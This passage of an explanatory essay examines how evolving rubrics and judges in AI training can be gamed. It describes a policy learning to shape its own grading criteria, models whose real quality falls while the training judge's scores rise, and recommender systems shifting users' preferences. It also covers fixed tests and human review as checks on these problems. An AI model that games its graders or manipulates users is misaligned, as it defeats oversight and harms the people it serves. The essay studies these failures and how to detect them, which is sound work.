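
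Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including a person's ratings at the time, their final ratings and their original preferences. Each either allows influence that people might reject or is too cautious to be useful in many cases. One objective permits a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing. In the paper's version of Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition.

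Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Bob's state of mind as part of the situation, so that one reward function covers all his preferences, still doesn't determine which version of Bob should judge a video. His current ratings could be used, but using them is what made it rewarding to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that people have a true reward function behind their changing opinions, or that anyone could learn it if they did. Spizzirri, writing two years later, also accepts that people or incentives could manipulate an open system's development.

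Rubrics that change during training give the policy a more direct way to influence the judge. In the method of Rezaei and colleagues, o3-mini reads the policy's answers to write criteria, and the grader then scores those same answers. Suppose two answers each earn 6 out of 10, but one ends with a checklist, and o3-mini adds a criterion worth 2 points for including one. That answer now earns 8 out of 12 and the other 6 out of 12, so training favours checklists. This is the intended result if checklists are useful, but if they only lead o3-mini to add points, the policy has learned to shape its own rubric. It can learn this without planning ahead, because the answer that prompts the new criterion is rewarded under it in the same step.

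The best practical reason to keep something fixed is that it lets people detect such changes. Because the second judge and its questions stayed the same, Yang and colleagues could tell that their models were getting worse. A judge with a constant bias might score every answer too high, but that wouldn't make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rose. If the second judge had also learned from the policy's answers, it might have come to reward the same tricks. A fixed test can still miss a fault, so developers may need to replace it occasionally, but they can run the old and new tests side by side when they do.

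### Who controls the revision rule?

The rule for changing the graders can be easy to overlook. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, much of this rule is a prompt for o3-mini to propose criteria that separate "genuinely helpful" answers from ones that game the system. The researchers wrote the prompt, OpenAI trained o3-mini, and the policy being trained generates the answers o3-mini examines. The people who wrote the original criteria have no further say once training starts. In Lu and colleagues' method, a formula determines which objectives gain weight. Neither method includes asking the people who will use the model whether they agree with a change.

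Developers could have a person approve each revision, but that person might just be another grader. Spizzirri makes this point about a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues to break hard oversight problems into simpler ones that people or trusted models can check. Human judgment in one round becomes the fixed target of the next, but is still only a record of what somebody endorsed. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on a list of criteria can be as easy to satisfy as a reward model.

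Human review differs more when the reviewer can reject the entire list, ask for an objective that nobody included, or stop the run. A language model could have the same powers, so they aren't unique to human review. But the target is supposed to serve people, and the people who will live with the system have a claim, which a grading model lacks, to decide what it should do. Those people may still judge badly, and a reviewer employed by the developer doesn't necessarily speak for them.

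How developers use a review can matter as much as who carries it out. If developers use approvals as rewards, training will favor whatever gets approved. Keeping approvals out of the reward reduces this effect, but doesn't remove it if developers keep revising a system until it passes. If reviewers have a 5% chance of wrongly approving any bad version and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is about 64%.

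Reviewers can also change as Bob did. People who use an assistant every day may come to share its standard for a good answer and then approve criteria they would once have rejected. Developers could detect this change by comparing them with people who rarely use the assistant, as in the earlier test for drift in the meaning of "transparency". The comparison wouldn't show which group was right, since regular users may have learned something the others haven't, but it would give developers a reason to ask why the standard had moved before training another model on it.
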